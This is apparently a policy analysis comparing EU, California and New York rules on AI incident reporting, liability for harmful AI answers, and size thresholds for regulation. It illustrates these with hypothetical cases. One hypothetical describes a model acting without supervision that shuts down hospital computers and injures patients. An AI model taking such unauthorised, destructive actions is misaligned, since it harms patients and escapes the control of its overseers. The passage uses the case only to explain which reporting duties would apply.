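### One wrong dose at three companies

Suppose an AI product tells a woman in Germany to take far too much of a painkiller, and she goes to hospital with serious liver damage. The product could come from any of three companies:

- a platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU, whose own model is below every computing threshold;
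- a frontier lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, whose chatbot has too few EU users for designation;
- a twelve-person firm whose health app runs on the lab's model.

| | What it must report | To whom | By when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Nothing about this case, but its risk assessment should cover dangerous health answers | European Commission | Yearly | An edited report, after the audit |
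| Frontier lab | The incident and possible corrections | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 15 days under the code of practice | Nothing automatically |
| Twelve-person firm | Nothing, unless its app is a medical device | National medical device authority | 10 or 15 days, depending on severity | A safety notice, if the firm has to issue one |

Nobody has to report the harm to California or New York, because their reporting rules don't cover harm of this kind. The EU's medical device rules apply to companies of any size, but whether an app counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An app that calculates a patient's dose probably counts, and one that offers general health information probably doesn't. The twelve-person firm therefore has a reason to describe its app vaguely.

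The lab could still report the app's mistake to the AI Office if it knew about it. Its duty covers serious incidents involving its model in other companies' products. Under the amended AI Act, a model supplier and the maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, and either can face a fine for failing to do so. That provision does not make the small firm report failures to its supplier, but a lab could require such reports in its rental contracts.

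Suppose the lab's model, acting without supervision, shuts down the computers of several New York hospitals in 2027, and more than 50 patients suffer serious injuries. The lab must report the incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If patients are still in danger, it must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the model was running inside the twelve-person firm's product, the firm has no duty under either law because it never trained a frontier model. It could still report the incident voluntarily, since both states must accept reports from members of the public.

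People outside government would see little of this. California exempts the reports from its public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will provide an anonymized yearly summary. Only a few developers have models above the threshold, so the summary would have to omit details that could identify a company, and may then be too vague to use. In the EU, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and any penalty, but it does not have to publish the incident reports.

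Some secrecy is justified, because a precise account of how a model disabled a hospital could help someone repeat it. That reason doesn't apply to errors such as a wrong painkiller dose. Regulators could publish a short description of such an error as soon as the company has corrected it, so that other companies could check their own products. Securities filings will not provide this information, since they rarely mention individual incidents.

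### Who pays the patient

Under the new Product Liability Directive, companies of any size must compensate people harmed by their defective products. Liability is strict and covers software, including AI, so the injured person must normally prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

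If the patient used the twelve-person firm's app, she could claim against the firm. If the model itself was defective, she could also claim against the lab, as the maker of a component. Each would owe her the full amount, so she could collect from the lab even if the firm could not pay.

A company that has paid a victim can usually recover money from the maker of the faulty component. Under the Directive, a company that builds another firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek repayment if the software maker was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. This broadly means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets.

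This exception doesn't help the twelve-person firm when it sells a health app, because the firm is then building someone else's software into its own product. It could help if the firm sold a dose-checking program to the platform. The platform would then pay the patient and, if it had signed the waiver, bear the whole loss. But the platform has to agree to the waiver, and a twelve-person supplier has little power to insist on it.

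A waiver also weakens the small firm's incentive to be careful. But in Shavell's model, a firm with few assets already had a weak incentive, and a platform that expects to bear the loss has a strong reason to test the program before using it. The exception therefore probably does little harm to safety, and may improve it where the platform is better at testing.

The Directive leaves two large uncertainties for AI answers. Products already on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, and it may be hard to say when an update makes a chatbot a new product. The Directive's preamble also excludes information as such from what counts as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The lab could argue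 that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient has a good counterargument, because software sold to answer health questions fails at its main function when it invents a dose. But no court has yet decided the question under the new rules.

### Reasons to regulate large firms more strictly

The main argument for size thresholds is that large platforms reach more people. If one user in a million sees the wrong dose each month, the platform exposes 60 people a month, 3,000 times as many as an app with 20,000 users. An hour of inspection can therefore prevent far more harm at the platform than at the app. The Omnibus gives the same reason for putting very large platforms under central supervision, citing their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

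A product's number of users is a poor guide to how badly it can hurt each one. Character.AI, the app that five families sued, had too few users worldwide to fall under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. Many small products can also do a lot of harm together, as nudify sites do. A regulator should therefore be able to designate a smaller service for the strictest duties when its users are mostly children or its subject is dangerous.

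Small firms also have less capacity to comply. A law that creates work for two full-time employees would occupy a sixth of the twelve-person firm's staff but a negligible share of the platform's. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) reports that the trade group's members found the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. ACT represents app makers, so this view is unsurprising, but independent evidence from privacy law supports it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied websites in the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The sites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Although this effect was short-term, it suggests that applying the same rules to everyone can favour the biggest firms.

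Limited capacity is a good reason to give small firms shorter documentation and cheaper audits, but a weak reason to excuse them from reporting that their product put someone in hospital. California's incident form requires only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The twelve-person firm could fill in a similar form in an afternoon. Lawmakers should use size thresholds for expensive duties and base incident reporting on how serious the harm is.

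Thresholds also give regulators a manageable number of companies to supervise. The Commission has designated 28 services under the Digital Services Act, few enough for a regulator to know well, whereas millions of developers build products on Google's models. Correcting a fault at one model supplier can also protect the users of thousands of small apps, but only if the fault is in the shared model. A regulator who inspected only Grok's own app would have missed the Tokyo chat app that undressed people in photos.

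### Weaknesses of size thresholds

A small developer can make a dangerous model. In SB 53, the California Legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation. Thresholds in computing power become outdated particularly fast, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 in a little over three years. The new model would probably be just as useful to an attacker, but its developer would have no duties under the California law.

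Lawmakers can update the thresholds, and according to a later analysis for the California Assembly, the state's technology department may advise on who the law should cover. The EU has a better remedy, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute fell below the threshold. Rules without thresholds, such as the Product Liability Directive and the ban on nudification tools, also set a minimum for everyone.

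Regulators also depend heavily on information from the companies they supervise. Platforms count their own users, write their own risk assessments, and choose and pay their auditors. Frontier developers know how much computing they used and write the safety plans they must follow. This reliance can go badly wrong, as it did when none of X's risk reports assessed Grok.

Supervising only a few firms makes this dependence worse, because the regulator can compare each firm with only a few others. The regulator may also depend on them for money. New York will charge large frontier developers to pay for its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This spares taxpayers and gives the office a steady income, but that income will come from a handful of labs. The state should set the charge by formula so that a lab cannot bargain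 over it during an investigation.

The EU has also added obstacles to enforcement. Under the Omnibus's preamble, officials need the company's consent to use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. A platform whose yearly assessment revealed dangerous dose answers could therefore refuse to let the AI Office use that evidence. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but may wait four months to hear whether it will. If 60 people a month see the wrong dose, another 240 would see it during that wait.

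The AI Office can check what companies tell it by inspecting their premises, ordering them to give access to their AI systems, and appointing outside experts. These powers will matter only if it has enough skilled staff, and the Omnibus promises "adequate resources" without giving a number. California protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but New York dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from its final law. Regulators can also test products themselves, as Ofcom did with Grok on X.

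A rule that exempts small firms can end up protecting large ones, because a company just below the threshold has a reason to stop growing, or at least to count its users conservatively. The economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusual number of French firms with 49 employees, just below the 50 at which many labour rules begin. The EU's small mid-cap category should make growth less burdensome, because a firm that hires its 250th employee no longer loses all the relief at once. The Digital Services Act still adds many duties at once when a service reaches 45 million users. A service with 44 million could start by publishing a risk assessment and take on the full audit only after it crosses the threshold. It would then have less reason to avoid crossing, and the public would learn about its risks earlier.
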